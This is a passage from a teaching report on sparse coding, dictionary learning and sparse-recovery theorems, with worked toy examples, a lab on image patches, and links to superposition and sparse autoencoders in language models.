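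The codes became sparser with training. The entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, and their kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, rose from 7.0 to 20. The reconstruction error was 10% of the images' variance. Teachers could point out that random atoms already gave a kurtosis of 7.0, because the penalty pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the atoms are. A sparse code is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is good, much as an easily explained latent turned out to be weak evidence in Anthropic's test with shuffled weights.

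Teachers should also be careful about calling this dictionary overcomplete, because it has only 192 atoms and a 16 × 16 patch has 256 pixels. The companion paper used 144 atoms for 12 × 12 patches, so m equals d. Olshausen and Field measure overcompleteness relative to the input's "meaningful dimensions", which are fewer than its pixels because the filter removes the highest frequencies. Even so, these well-known atoms come from dictionaries that are much smaller relative to their inputs than those of the SAEs students will see later.

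### Why PCA gives different atoms

For comparison, Olshausen and Field computed the 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches. The components are waves that extend over the whole patch, and hardly any resemble a receptive field in V1. The first few can mislead students because they look oriented, but they look that way only because each combines a small number of low frequencies. Images with the same amplitude spectrum as natural images but random phases contain no edges, yet their principal components look identical.

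PCA cannot distinguish the two kinds of image because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. These correlations determine how much of each frequency an image contains but not how the waves line up, and edges occur where waves of many frequencies line up. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field demonstrate this with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated a new image that matched the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and the lines disappeared. When they matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks instead, the lines came back.

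Students can work through an example with the toy atoms. Suppose half the signals are multiples of a₁ and half are multiples of a₃, with equal variance. The principal axes are (0.89, 0.45), midway between the two atoms, and (0.45, −0.89), at right angles to the first. A signal equal to a₁ needs two coefficients, 0.89 and 0.45, although a single atom produced it. PCA would return the same axes for a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, which has no atoms to find. PCA also never returns more axes than there are dimensions. Independent component analysis (ICA), a related method, drops the Gaussian and orthogonal assumptions. In the form that Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) describe, however, it still allows no more atoms than dimensions and does not model noise separately.

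### K-SVD as another way to alternate

Aharon and colleagues keep the two steps but change how each one works. They replace the penalty with a hard limit, so K-SVD minimises the total squared error over all signals, subject to each code having at most k non-zero entries.

It finds the codes with a pursuit algorithm, and the simplest to teach is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). OMP picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the signal, fits its coefficient by least squares, and subtracts the result. It then picks the atom that best matches the remainder, refits all the coefficients chosen so far, and continues until it has k atoms or nothing remains. For (1.2, 1.6), it picks a₃ and stops because the remainder is zero. For (1.6, 0.8), a₁ and a₃ tie with inner products of 1.6. If OMP takes a₁ first, it adds a₂ and returns (1.6, 0.8, 0). If it takes a₃ first, it adds a₁ and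 returns (1, 0, 1). Both codes reconstruct the signal exactly with two atoms, so which one OMP returns depends on an arbitrary tie-break.

K-SVD then updates one atom at a time. For atom j, it

1. collects the signals whose codes use atom j;
2. subtracts the contribution of every other atom from each of these signals, leaving a matrix of remainders;
3. uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the single direction, with one coefficient per signal, that best fits this matrix;
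4. makes that direction the new atom and those numbers its new coefficients.

For example, if two signals use the atom and their remainders are (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the new atom is (0.6, 0.8) and the coefficients are 2 and 1, whatever the atom was before. The SVD returns a direction of length 1, so no separate rule for norms is needed. The calculation must include only signals that already use the atom, because a fit to all the signals would give nearly every one a non-zero coefficient.

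K-SVD differs from its predecessors in updating an atom and its coefficients simultaneously. Olshausen and Field's update moves the dictionary a small way towards the best one for the current codes. The method of optimal directions (MOD), another classical algorithm, computes that best dictionary directly, but it also leaves the codes unchanged until the next pursuit. Students may ask why K-SVD needs the pursuit if its second step also improves the codes. The second step cannot switch a signal to a different atom, so without the pursuit each signal would keep the atoms first chosen for it.

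Clustering is a good starting point for machine-learning students. With k = 1 and every coefficient fixed at 1, K-SVD is exactly k-means, the standard algorithm that assigns each point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. The comparison also prepares students to see that K-SVD, like k-means, can settle in a poor local minimum. K-SVD's error is certain to fall at each iteration only if the pursuit finds codes at least as good as the old ones, though Aharon and colleagues report that the algorithm converged in all their experiments.

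Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein tested how well K-SVD recovers known atoms using 1,500 artificial signals of dimension 20, each a combination of three atoms from a random dictionary of 50. K-SVD found more of the atoms than competing algorithms did. For images, they trained 441 atoms on 11,000 patches of faces, each 8 × 8 pixels, with at most 10 atoms per patch, which makes the dictionary nearly seven times overcomplete. They judged this dictionary by how well it filled in missing pixels and compressed a new face, and did not assess what the atoms meant.

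### A lab on image patches

The materials for a lab are free. Olshausen's page *Sparse coding simulation software* provides his Matlab program with both the whitened and the raw images, and UC Berkeley's course *VS265* has used the program and the whitened images for homework. The ngc-learn version runs on the same photographs. For a single class, the ready-made routines in scikit-learn, a Python library, are quicker. Mudrik and Pitkow's *Tutorial 1*, for the online school Neuromatch, uses them in an 80-minute session on sparsity.

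Students should begin with artificial data, because a program that cannot recover planted atoms cannot be trusted on photographs. The set-up of Aharon and colleagues is small enough for this. An instructor with more time can add a stage with a fixed dictionary, as in the University of Bremen's *Natural scenes and sparse coding in visual cortex* (2017), where students build a set of Gabor functions by hand and use it for the coding tasks. This lets students practise sparse coding by itself before they combine it with dictionary learning.

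A reasonable first run on the natural images uses 12 × 12 patches from the whitened photographs, 144 atoms and batches of 100 patches. With unit atoms and an L1 penalty, the best code for a patch is all zeros once λ reaches twice the largest absolute inner product between the patch and any atom. For (1.2, 1.6) in the toy dictionary, this threshold is λ = 4. Students can compute the threshold for a few hundred patches, start with λ at about a tenth of the typical value, and then adjust it.

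Once the first run has produced edge-like features, each group can change one setting and try to explain from its own measurements why the results got worse. The table lists the expected result of each change.

| Change | Atoms that tend to result | Measurement that reveals the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images in place of whitened ones | Broad and blurry, like the first principal components | Error concentrated at high frequencies |
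| λ close to zero, with m at least d | Noise, hardly changed from the random start | Error near zero and dense codes |
| λ close to its ceiling | Also noise, hardly changed | Error near 100% of the variance and empty codes |
| m several times d | Some edges, with dead atoms and near-duplicates | How often each atom is active, and the cosine similarities between atoms |
| No control of atom length | Atoms that keep growing while the codes shrink | Average atom length over time |

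The two kinds of noise-like atoms are the most instructive because they look alike but need opposite fixes. When λ is almost zero and the random atoms span the whole space, the first step reconstructs every patch almost perfectly. The remainder x − Dz is then nearly zero, so the dictionary barely changes. When λ is too large, the codes are all zero, and so is the update. Noise-like atoms can also result from training too briefly, or from whitening the images without removing the highest frequencies, which amplifies the noise at those frequencies.

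Blurry, wave-like atoms usually mean the images need whitening. They can also appear on unwhitened images when m is well below d and the penalty is weak, because the dictionary then reconstructs best by spanning the same space as the leading principal components. Zhong similarly notes that an autoencoder without a non-linearity reduces to PCA. If a small m and a weak penalty are the cause, raising λ or adding atoms helps. A few broad atoms are normal and appeared in the 1996 results too. A group that wants to compare its dictionary with PCA should compute the components on the raw patches, because whitening removes most of the differences in variance that PCA uses to rank directions.

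A dead atom stays dead because its update is proportional to its coefficient, which is always zero. Aharon and colleagues replace any rarely used atom with the signal that the dictionary currently represents worst, rescaled to length 1. They do the same with one atom of any pair that has become too similar. Near-duplicate atoms can also disturb the pursuit. When Perrinet (2015) adapted scikit-learn's image-denoising example to this task, OMP stopped early with a warning that the dictionary was linearly dependent.

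Classes that use scikit-learn may find that their atoms do not look like the published ones. Perrinet (2017) had this problem in *Reproducing Olshausen's classical SparseNet (part 1)* and blamed the lack of control over competition between atoms, along with the library's rule that every atom has length 1. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the posted notebook stops with a programming error before it draws any atoms. The length rule cannot be the whole explanation, since ngc-learn also imposes it and still learns edge detectors. Some atoms in ngc-learn's dictionaries have no interpretable pattern, though there are fewer of these when a soft threshold sets small coefficients to exactly zero.

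Before handing in their pictures, students should compute the share of atoms active on a typical patch and the share of patches on which a typical atom is active, both for the trained dictionary and for a random one with the same λ. Graham calls these population sparseness and lifetime sparseness. The Cauchy penalty leaves few exact zeros, so students who use it will have to choose a cut-off for "active" and report it.

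## Showing when a sparse code can be recovered

In the image lab, students compute a sparse code for each patch, but they cannot tell whether a different code, just as sparse, would have reconstructed the patch equally well. Mathematicians and engineers largely answered this question in the early 2000s for the case where the dictionary D is known and only the code z is unknown. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) collects the main results, with proofs short enough for a blackboard.

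### From infinitely many codes to one

The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be linearly independent, so some nonzero vector n satisfies Dn = 0. If Dz = x, then D(z + tn) = x for every number t, so x has infinitely many codes. All the solutions of Dn = 0 make up the null space of D, which has at least m − d dimensions. For an SAE with d = 768 and m = 24,576, that is at least 23,808 dimensions, so the equation x = Dz alone hardly restricts the code.

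Sparsity can narrow the possible codes to one because nonzero null vectors cannot be arbitrarily sparse. Suppose z and z′ both reconstruct x exactly, each with at most k atoms. Their difference is a null vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. If every nonzero null vector has more than 2k nonzero entries, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, or equivalently the smallest number of nonzero entries in a nonzero null vector. The argument above therefore proves that a code with

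k < spark(D)/2

atoms is the only code that sparse. Students can also prove a converse. If the spark is 2k or less, take a null vector with at most 2k nonzero entries and split these into two groups of at most k. The first group, and the second group with its signs reversed, are two different codes for the same signal. The spark condition is therefore exact for the dictionary as a whole, although a particular signal may have a unique code even when the condition fails.

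The spark is at most d + 1, and a dictionary of random Gaussian numbers reaches this maximum with probability 1. With d = 768, codes that use at most 384 of its atoms are unique. This guarantee has limited practical use. Computing the spark of a given dictionary means searching through subsets of its atoms, which is infeasible at this size. The spark also doesn't measure how close atoms are to being linearly dependent. Two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 are still linearly independent, but a tiny error in x would make it impossible to tell them apart.

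### Coherence and the L1 relaxation

Coherence is much easier to compute. With atoms of length 1, it is the largest absolute entry of DᵀD off the diagonal, written μ. A single inequality is enough to show what it implies. Take the inner product of Dn = 0 with atom j. The entry nⱼ must cancel the contributions of all the other entries, each multiplied by a similarity of at most μ, so

|nⱼ| ≤ μ(‖n‖₁ − |nⱼ|), and hence |nⱼ| ≤ μ/(1 + μ) · ‖n‖₁

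No entry can hold more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the vector's total absolute value. A null vector therefore needs at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero entries, which means that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. It follows that a code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Proving that the sparsest code is unique does not provide a way to find it. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every dictionary. The L1 relaxation, also called basis pursuit, instead finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy Dz = x. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

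The same inequality shows when minimizing the L1 norm recovers the sparse code. Suppose we add a nonzero null vector n to a code z with k active atoms. The entries of n on the active atoms can lower the norm by at most the sum of their absolute values, while the entries on the inactive atoms raise it by the sum of theirs. If the active entries always account for less than half of ‖n‖₁, every such change increases the norm, so z is the L1 solution. The inequality limits their share to kμ/(1 + μ), which is below one half exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. The condition that makes the code unique therefore also ensures that L1 minimization finds it.

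Earlier work had covered dictionaries made of two orthogonal bases. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) extended it to general dictionaries. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), the greedy method in the K-SVD lesson, succeeds under the same condition. If c is the largest absolute value of any coefficient, the inner product between the signal and the atom with that coefficient is at least c(1 − (k − 1)μ) in absolute value, while for a wrong atom it is at most ckμ.

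*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a finer condition that covers both methods. It defines the cumulative coherence μ₁(k) as the largest total similarity between one atom and any k others, and recovery of a code that uses k atoms succeeds if μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1. Suppose that one pair of atoms has a similarity of 0.4 and every other pair has at most 0.01. The condition based on ordinary coherence guarantees recovery only for codes that use one atom, because it treats every pair as if its similarity were 0.4. Tropp's condition guarantees recovery for codes that use up to 11 atoms.

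### Three atoms at 120 degrees

An example in the plane lets students check all of this by hand. The atoms are unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The three atoms add up to zero and any two are independent, so every null vector is a multiple of (1, 1, 1) and the spark is 3. Any two atoms have a cosine similarity of −0.5, so μ = 0.5 and 1 + 1/μ is also 3. The spark and coherence conditions therefore both require k < 1.5, so they guarantee that a code with one atom is unique but don't cover codes with two.

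Now let x = d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (0.75, 0.433). Every code for x has the form (1 + t, 0.5 + t, t), and three of these codes use two atoms.

| t | Code | Sum of absolute values | Non-negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | Yes |
| −0.5 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) | 1.0 | No |
| −1 | (0, −0.5, −1) | 1.5 | No |

The signal x = d₁ + 0.5d₂ thus equals 0.5d₁ − 0.5d₃, and L1 minimisation returns that second code even though d₁ and d₂ produced the signal. This happens because two entries of the null vector (1, 1, 1) hold two-thirds of its total, while L1 recovery requires them to hold less than half. Lowering t from 0 therefore shrinks two coefficients while only one grows. OMP can also fail, because d₁ and d₃ tie for the first choice and later ties allow it to return any of the three codes. Although d₂ helped to produce x, its inner product with x is zero because its overlap with d₁ cancels its own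 contribution.

If the code must be non-negative, as in an SAE with ReLU, t cannot be below 0. Any t above 0 adds the third atom and increases the L1 total. The first code is then both the sparsest and the one with the smallest L1 total, so minimizing the L1 total under this constraint recovers the code that produced the signal.

Non-negativity does not always rule out a second code, though students may conclude that it does. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the start of the report, two non-negative codes reconstruct the signal (1.6, 0.8) using two atoms each. Whether a second code is possible depends on the signs of the null vector's entries. If two non-negative codes reconstruct the same signal with at most k atoms each, they differ by a null vector with at most k positive and at most k negative entries. The null vector (1, 1, 1) has three positive entries, so it rules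 out a second code at k = 2. The dictionary from the start of the report has the null vector (0.6, 0.8, −1), with two positive entries and one negative, so a second code is possible.

The 120-degree example also shows that L1 can recover a code at a sparsity level the theorem does not cover. If d₁ and d₃ had produced x with weights 0.5 and −0.5, L1 would have recovered those weights. In this dictionary, L1 recovers every two-atom code whose coefficients have opposite signs and none whose coefficients have the same sign, so a student who tried random signs would see it work half the time.

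### The guarantee at the size of an SAE

With more atoms than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that SAE researchers often use, has activation vectors with d = 768. For an SAE 32 times as wide, m = 24,576 and the bound is 0.0355. With μ at this bound, (1 + 1/μ)/2 is about 14.6, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms. Reaching 14 requires a dictionary in which every pair of atoms is equally similar. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.21, which reduces the guarantee to two atoms.

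Published SAEs of this size usually have more than 14 active latents per token. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) describes one for each of 12 points in the model, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page lists the width as 24,576. The average number of active latents per token is 12.2 at layer 0, 14.7 at layer 1 and 71.1 at layer 9. Only layer 0's average is within the guarantee's limit of 14, and some tokens there probably exceed it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), an SAE of the same width at layer 8 has 42.9 active latents on average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses targets of 16, 32 and 64, all above 14.

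Changing the number of atoms would not help much. When m is far larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so the guarantee needs roughly (2k − 1)² dimensions to cover k active atoms. That is about 4,000 dimensions for 32 active latents and about 20,000 for 71.

Trained dictionaries are also far from the best case. At about 32 active latents on GPT-2 small, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an average of 161 duplicated atoms in ReLU SAEs and 27 in TopK SAEs. A single pair of atoms with a similarity of 0.95 reduces the guarantee to codes with one active atom. Nelson and colleagues note that many trained SAEs also contain nearly opposite atoms, which push the coherence close to 1 as well. Coherence overstates this second problem when codes are non-negative, because one atom of the pair represents the positive direction and the other the negative.

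Reconstruction error weakens the guarantee further. If a code with k atoms reconstructs x to within ε, the sparsest code that does so may differ from it by as much as

2ε/√(1 − (2k − 1)μ)

Bloom's SAE at layer 0 explains 99.15% of the variance, so its error is about 9% of the typical length of a centred activation. With 12 active atoms and the lowest possible coherence, the formula multiplies that error by 4.7, so the code could be wrong by more than 40% of that length and still satisfy the theorem. For L1 with noise, the guarantee requires k < (1 + 1/μ)/4, which allows at most seven active atoms here.

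### Why a failed guarantee does not mean failed recovery

A dictionary that meets the coherence condition has unique codes, but the condition is not necessary, so SAE codes with 40 active latents may be unique even if the dictionary does not meet it.

Bruckstein and colleagues demonstrate the gap with an experiment that a class can repeat. They drew a random Gaussian dictionary with d = 100 and m = 200, generated codes with randomly placed Gaussian coefficients, and tried to recover each code from Dz, running 100 trials at every sparsity level. The dictionary's coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for codes that use one atom, but both L1 and OMP succeeded up to 26 atoms. The spark of such a dictionary is 101, so the sparsest code is unique up to 50 atoms, but the algorithms start to miss it somewhere between 26 and 50. Students should predict the result from the coherence before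 they run the code. They can also repeat the test with coefficients of ±1, which removes the small advantage that OMP has over L1 with Gaussian coefficients.

Coherence guarantees are so pessimistic because their proof treats every pair of atoms as if it were the most similar pair and assumes that all the overlaps add up instead of partly cancelling. In a random dictionary with d = 768, the typical similarity is only about 0.036 and its sign varies. If 64 atoms are active with coefficients of 1, their combined overlap with an inactive atom is typically about 0.29, but the coherence of 0.21 only guarantees that it is at most 64 × 0.21 ≈ 13.4.

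The signals that do cause failure can be very unusual. Suppose that a dictionary for recordings of 1,024 samples contains every single-sample spike and every pure wave, two orthogonal bases with a coherence of 1/32. The uniqueness guarantee for such a pair is stronger than the general one and covers any code with fewer than 32 atoms. It cannot be extended to 32, because 32 evenly spaced spikes are exactly the sum of 32 evenly spaced waves. Bruckstein and colleagues report that in simulations L1 typically found the sparsest code up to about d/4 atoms, or 256 here, so a recording has to be as regular as that row of spikes for L1 to fail at 32.

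The restricted isometry property (RIP) captures more of this behaviour because it concerns whole groups of atoms. A dictionary has the RIP of order s with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. Any constant below 1 at order 2k makes codes with k atoms unique, since Dz cannot then be zero for a nonzero z with 2k entries. Bruckstein and colleagues cite a stronger result by Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao: if the constant at order 2k is at most 0.41, L1 recovers every code with k atoms, and it remains stable under noise.

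The 120-degree dictionary is a good test of whether students understand that a dictionary can fail one sufficient condition for recovery and still satisfy another. Its restricted isometry constant of order 2 is 0.5, which is too large for the result of Candès and Tao to guarantee recovery of even a one-atom code, but the coherence theorem does guarantee it.

Nobody can check the RIP directly at the size of an SAE. With m = 24,576 and k = 32, there are about 10¹⁹² groups of 64 atoms. Mathematicians can, however, prove that a random dictionary has the property with high probability. This led to the main result of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from few measurements. Here z is the vector to be recovered and the d entries of x are the measurements. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*,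 state the usual form, in which about

d ≥ C · k log(m/k)

measurements are enough for some constant C, and they note that random Gaussian and random ±1 matrices qualify. The logarithm has a simple interpretation. There are so many ways to choose k atoms from m that naming one choice takes roughly k log₂(m/k) bits, and the measurements have to carry at least that much information.

Several people reached similar results at about the same time. Candès, Justin Romberg and Tao announced in 2004 that L1 minimization typically succeeds when the measurements are randomly chosen frequencies of a signal. David Donoho, and separately Candès and Tao, showed that for Gaussian matrices with a fixed ratio of d to m, the permitted k grows in proportion to d, whereas the coherence bound lets it grow only in proportion to √d.

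The value of the constant C matters when students put numbers in. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 920 dimensions are enough for a million concepts with 100 active at once, which is 100 × ln(10,000) with C set to 1. Bruckstein and colleagues give a more precise threshold for L1 and a Gaussian dictionary. When m is much larger than d, typical codes are recoverable up to about k = d/(2 ln(m/d)). This formula gives about 1,300 dimensions for the same problem. Both figures are well below 4,096, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues give as a typical width for a language model.

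For d = 768 and m = 24,576, the different results give very different limits.

| Result | Dictionary | Largest k | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Best conceivable | 14 | L1 and OMP recover every code |
| Coherence | Random | 2 | L1 and OMP recover every code |
| L1 threshold | Random Gaussian | About 110 | L1 recovers a typical code |
| Spark | Random Gaussian | 384 | The code is unique, with no efficient way to find it |

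The figure of 110 is approximate. For the 100 × 200 experiment, where m is only twice d, the same formula gives 72, far more than the 26 atoms at which recovery was still reliable.

Bloom's averages of 12 to 71 all lie below 110, but this doesn't show that his SAEs have recoverable codes, because training does not draw atoms at random and the features in text do not occur in random combinations. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that correlations in language lead to highly coherent dictionaries that violate the standard assumptions. Violating them does not by itself show that the codes are faulty, but the paper also reports evidence of a fault: an L1 SAE with about 22 active latents shrank their activations by about 25%. Nelson and colleagues propose checking the RIP only on combinations of atoms that actually occur. Another option is to design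 the dictionary around the theorems, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which derives spark and cumulative-coherence guarantees for a specially structured dictionary.

### Mistaking a theorem about codes for one about dictionaries

The most common student error is to think that a unique sparse code means the SAE has found the true features. Spark, coherence and the RIP are properties of whatever dictionary one supplies, and a random dictionary scores well on them even though its atoms mean nothing.

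Rotating all three atoms in the 120-degree example by 30 degrees puts them at 30, 150 and 270 degrees and leaves the spark, the coherence and the RIP constants unchanged. The signal x = (0.75, 0.433) also lies at 30 degrees, so it is now 0.866 times the first atom. The theorem guarantees that this one-atom code is sparser than any other code for x in the rotated dictionary. It is also sparser than the true code, but it is wrong about where the signal came from, because d₁ and d₂ produced x and neither is in the rotated dictionary.

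Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish the identifiability of the code from that of the dictionary D, which also depends on how varied the data are. In their experiments on artificial data, an iterative L1 solver given the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tested, even in combinations absent from the training data. The same solver did not do as well with dictionaries learned by SAEs, because many of the learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions.

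A related mistake is applying the theorems to an SAE's one-pass encoder. They describe only the best code for a signal, or the code that L1 or OMP finds. O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder must get some codes wrong even when the RIP holds and every code is recoverable. Teachers can help students avoid both mistakes by having them write next to each theorem which of x, D and z it takes as given and which method produces the rest.

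## Connecting compressed sensing to superposition in neural networks

In compressed sensing an engineer designs the measurements, usually at random, whereas in a neural network training determines them. If a layer with d dimensions holds more than d features, later layers have to read the values of all those features from only d activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to show whether training alone produces such superposition.

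### A network that learns its own measurements

Elhage and colleagues generated the features themselves. Each of m features is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the notation used so far, the network computes

x = Dz

ẑ = ReLU(Dᵀx + b)

and training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. (The paper writes x for the features, h for the hidden layer and W for D, so students should translate the symbols first.) This is the reverse of an SAE, because the toy network squeezes a wide code into a narrow layer and then rebuilds the code.

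Without the ReLU, the network keeps the d most important features at right angles and drops the rest, as PCA would, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the number of features it keeps depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features of unequal importance with two hidden dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only two. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

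The smallest case, worked out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), explains the change. Two on/off features share one dimension, with atoms +1 and −1. If one feature is on, the ReLU sets the other's negative value to zero, and both outputs are correct. If both are on, they cancel and the output is (0, 0). When each feature is on independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p, so sharing the dimension is better when p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without.

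### Five features in two dimensions

A good exercise uses the pentagon, whose atoms p₁ to p₅ have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and all other pairs have −0.81. The table shows the readings when the active features have the value 1, first as raw inner products and then after adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU.

| Active features | Inner products with p₁ to p₅ | Output |
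|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the ReLU removes the large negative interference without changing the true value. The bias removes the small positive interference but also shrinks the true value. Trained networks compensate with longer atoms. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, an active value of 1 gives an output of 1, but a value of 0.5 gives 0.28, and any value below 0.31 gives 0.

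No better decoder could fix the failure in the third row. Since p₁ + p₃ = 0.62p₂, features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation vector as feature 2 at 0.62, and L1 minimisation would also choose feature 2. This is consistent with the theorems on sparse codes, which guarantee unique codes only for k = 1 when a dictionary has more than two atoms in a plane. Training still settles on the pentagon because such collisions are rare. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have one, and about 4% have exactly two that are not neighbours.

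Students can also compute how much of a dimension each feature gets. The squared similarities between one atom and the other four add up to 1.5. The total over all five atoms is 7.5, which Shi and colleagues show is the minimum for five unit vectors in a plane. For unit vectors, Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of its squared similarities with the other features. Here s is 1.5, so each feature gets two-fifths of a dimension, and the five shares add up to the two dimensions available.

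In a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few fractions as sparsity rose. Many features had a share of one half, which is the value for opposite pairs. Others had three-quarters (a tetrahedron), two-thirds (a triangle, the 120-degree dictionary from the recovery lesson) or two-fifths. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this regularity is specific to their model. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic objective instead tends to put its shared features in one large block.

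Correlations between features affect how the network arranges their directions. Features that always switch on together usually end up at right angles, or side by side if there is no room for that. The second row of the table shows one advantage of being side by side: each feature's positive interference makes up for the other's bias. With even less room, the two merge into one direction, their principal component. In a network with three such pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when the features were active at most 5% of the time, and all three had merged by about 25%. Features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions.

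Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as closely related to compressed sensing. They cite its recovery results and the fact that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But their experiments do not test the recovery theorems, because the toy network reconstructs its features in one pass.

### Word vectors and BERT

Researchers had applied sparse coding to language representations well before 2022. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces this work back through several generations of word vectors. A common test was word intrusion, in which people try to pick out an intruder from a group of words that score highly on one coordinate.

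- Faruqui and colleagues (2015) learned sparse codes for existing word vectors, and accuracy on the intrusion test rose from 57% to 71%.
- SPINE, a sparse autoencoder that Subramanian and colleagues published in 2017, scored higher on the test than Faruqui's method.
- Arora and colleagues (2018) obtained more interpretable results from sparse coding on a "police lineup" test, in which people pick a word's true senses from a list that includes decoys.
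- Yun and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to all the layers of BERT, an early transformer, and found that word meanings separated more clearly in later layers.

SPINE is a useful example for students who think SAEs for language began in 2023. SPINE and similar studies show that sparse coordinates are easier for people to interpret, but they are weak evidence for superposition because they do not count the features in a representation.

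### What changes in a trained language model

*The matrix is learned and unknown.* Training fits D to the features that occur, so the proof that random dictionaries have the restricted isometry property doesn't apply. We also don't know D, so the problem becomes dictionary learning, which needs different theorems. Training could also produce a better matrix than a random one. In one toy network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set ended up almost orthogonal to each other.

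*Features co-occur and nest.* A text about a poodle is also about a dog and an animal. Such features don't fit the random sets of active atoms assumed for the L1 threshold or the independent coefficients assumed in Olshausen and Field's prior. Guarantees that cover every sparse code still hold if D meets their conditions. Nesting also affects which atoms an SAE learns.

The exact theory assumes x = Dz, but activations also have a remainder. The noisy version allows an error of bounded norm. In a network, this error may include features missing from the dictionary. Training on more examples averages out random noise but does not remove this kind of error.

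*Some features take several dimensions.* In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. This challenges the assumption that each feature has one atom and one coefficient. An SAE with non-negative codes needs at least three atoms to cover a plane, and if they are 120 degrees apart, none would stand for a day. Seven atoms, one for each day, would be easier to interpret, but when spaced evenly around the circle they have a coherence of 0.90, so the coherence theorem covers only codes with one active atom. In either case, the number of active atoms no longer equals the number of active features.

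### Linearly represented and linearly readable

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if x = Dz, so that each active feature adds a multiple of its atom. They are linearly readable (the paper's term is "accessible") if each feature also has a probe, a fixed vector whose inner product with x gives the feature's value to within an error ε.

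The two on/off features in one dimension meet the first condition but not the second. According to Shi and colleagues, the best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature for any p, while the ReLU decoder explains 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition. A poor linear probe score therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

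Features can be linearly readable even when their atoms overlap. In the first toy dictionary, the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) perfectly read the features with atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's atom. A third atom in the plane makes perfect probes impossible. An SAE latent's encoder weights can likewise differ from its atom to reduce interference from other features. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which every feature's probe is almost at right angles to its atom.

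They then ask how many dimensions linear reading needs if it must work for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1. Their upper bound comes from random atoms. If every pair has a similarity below ε/k, then k active features add less than ε to any reading, and about k² log m dimensions are enough to achieve this. The lower bound has the order

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

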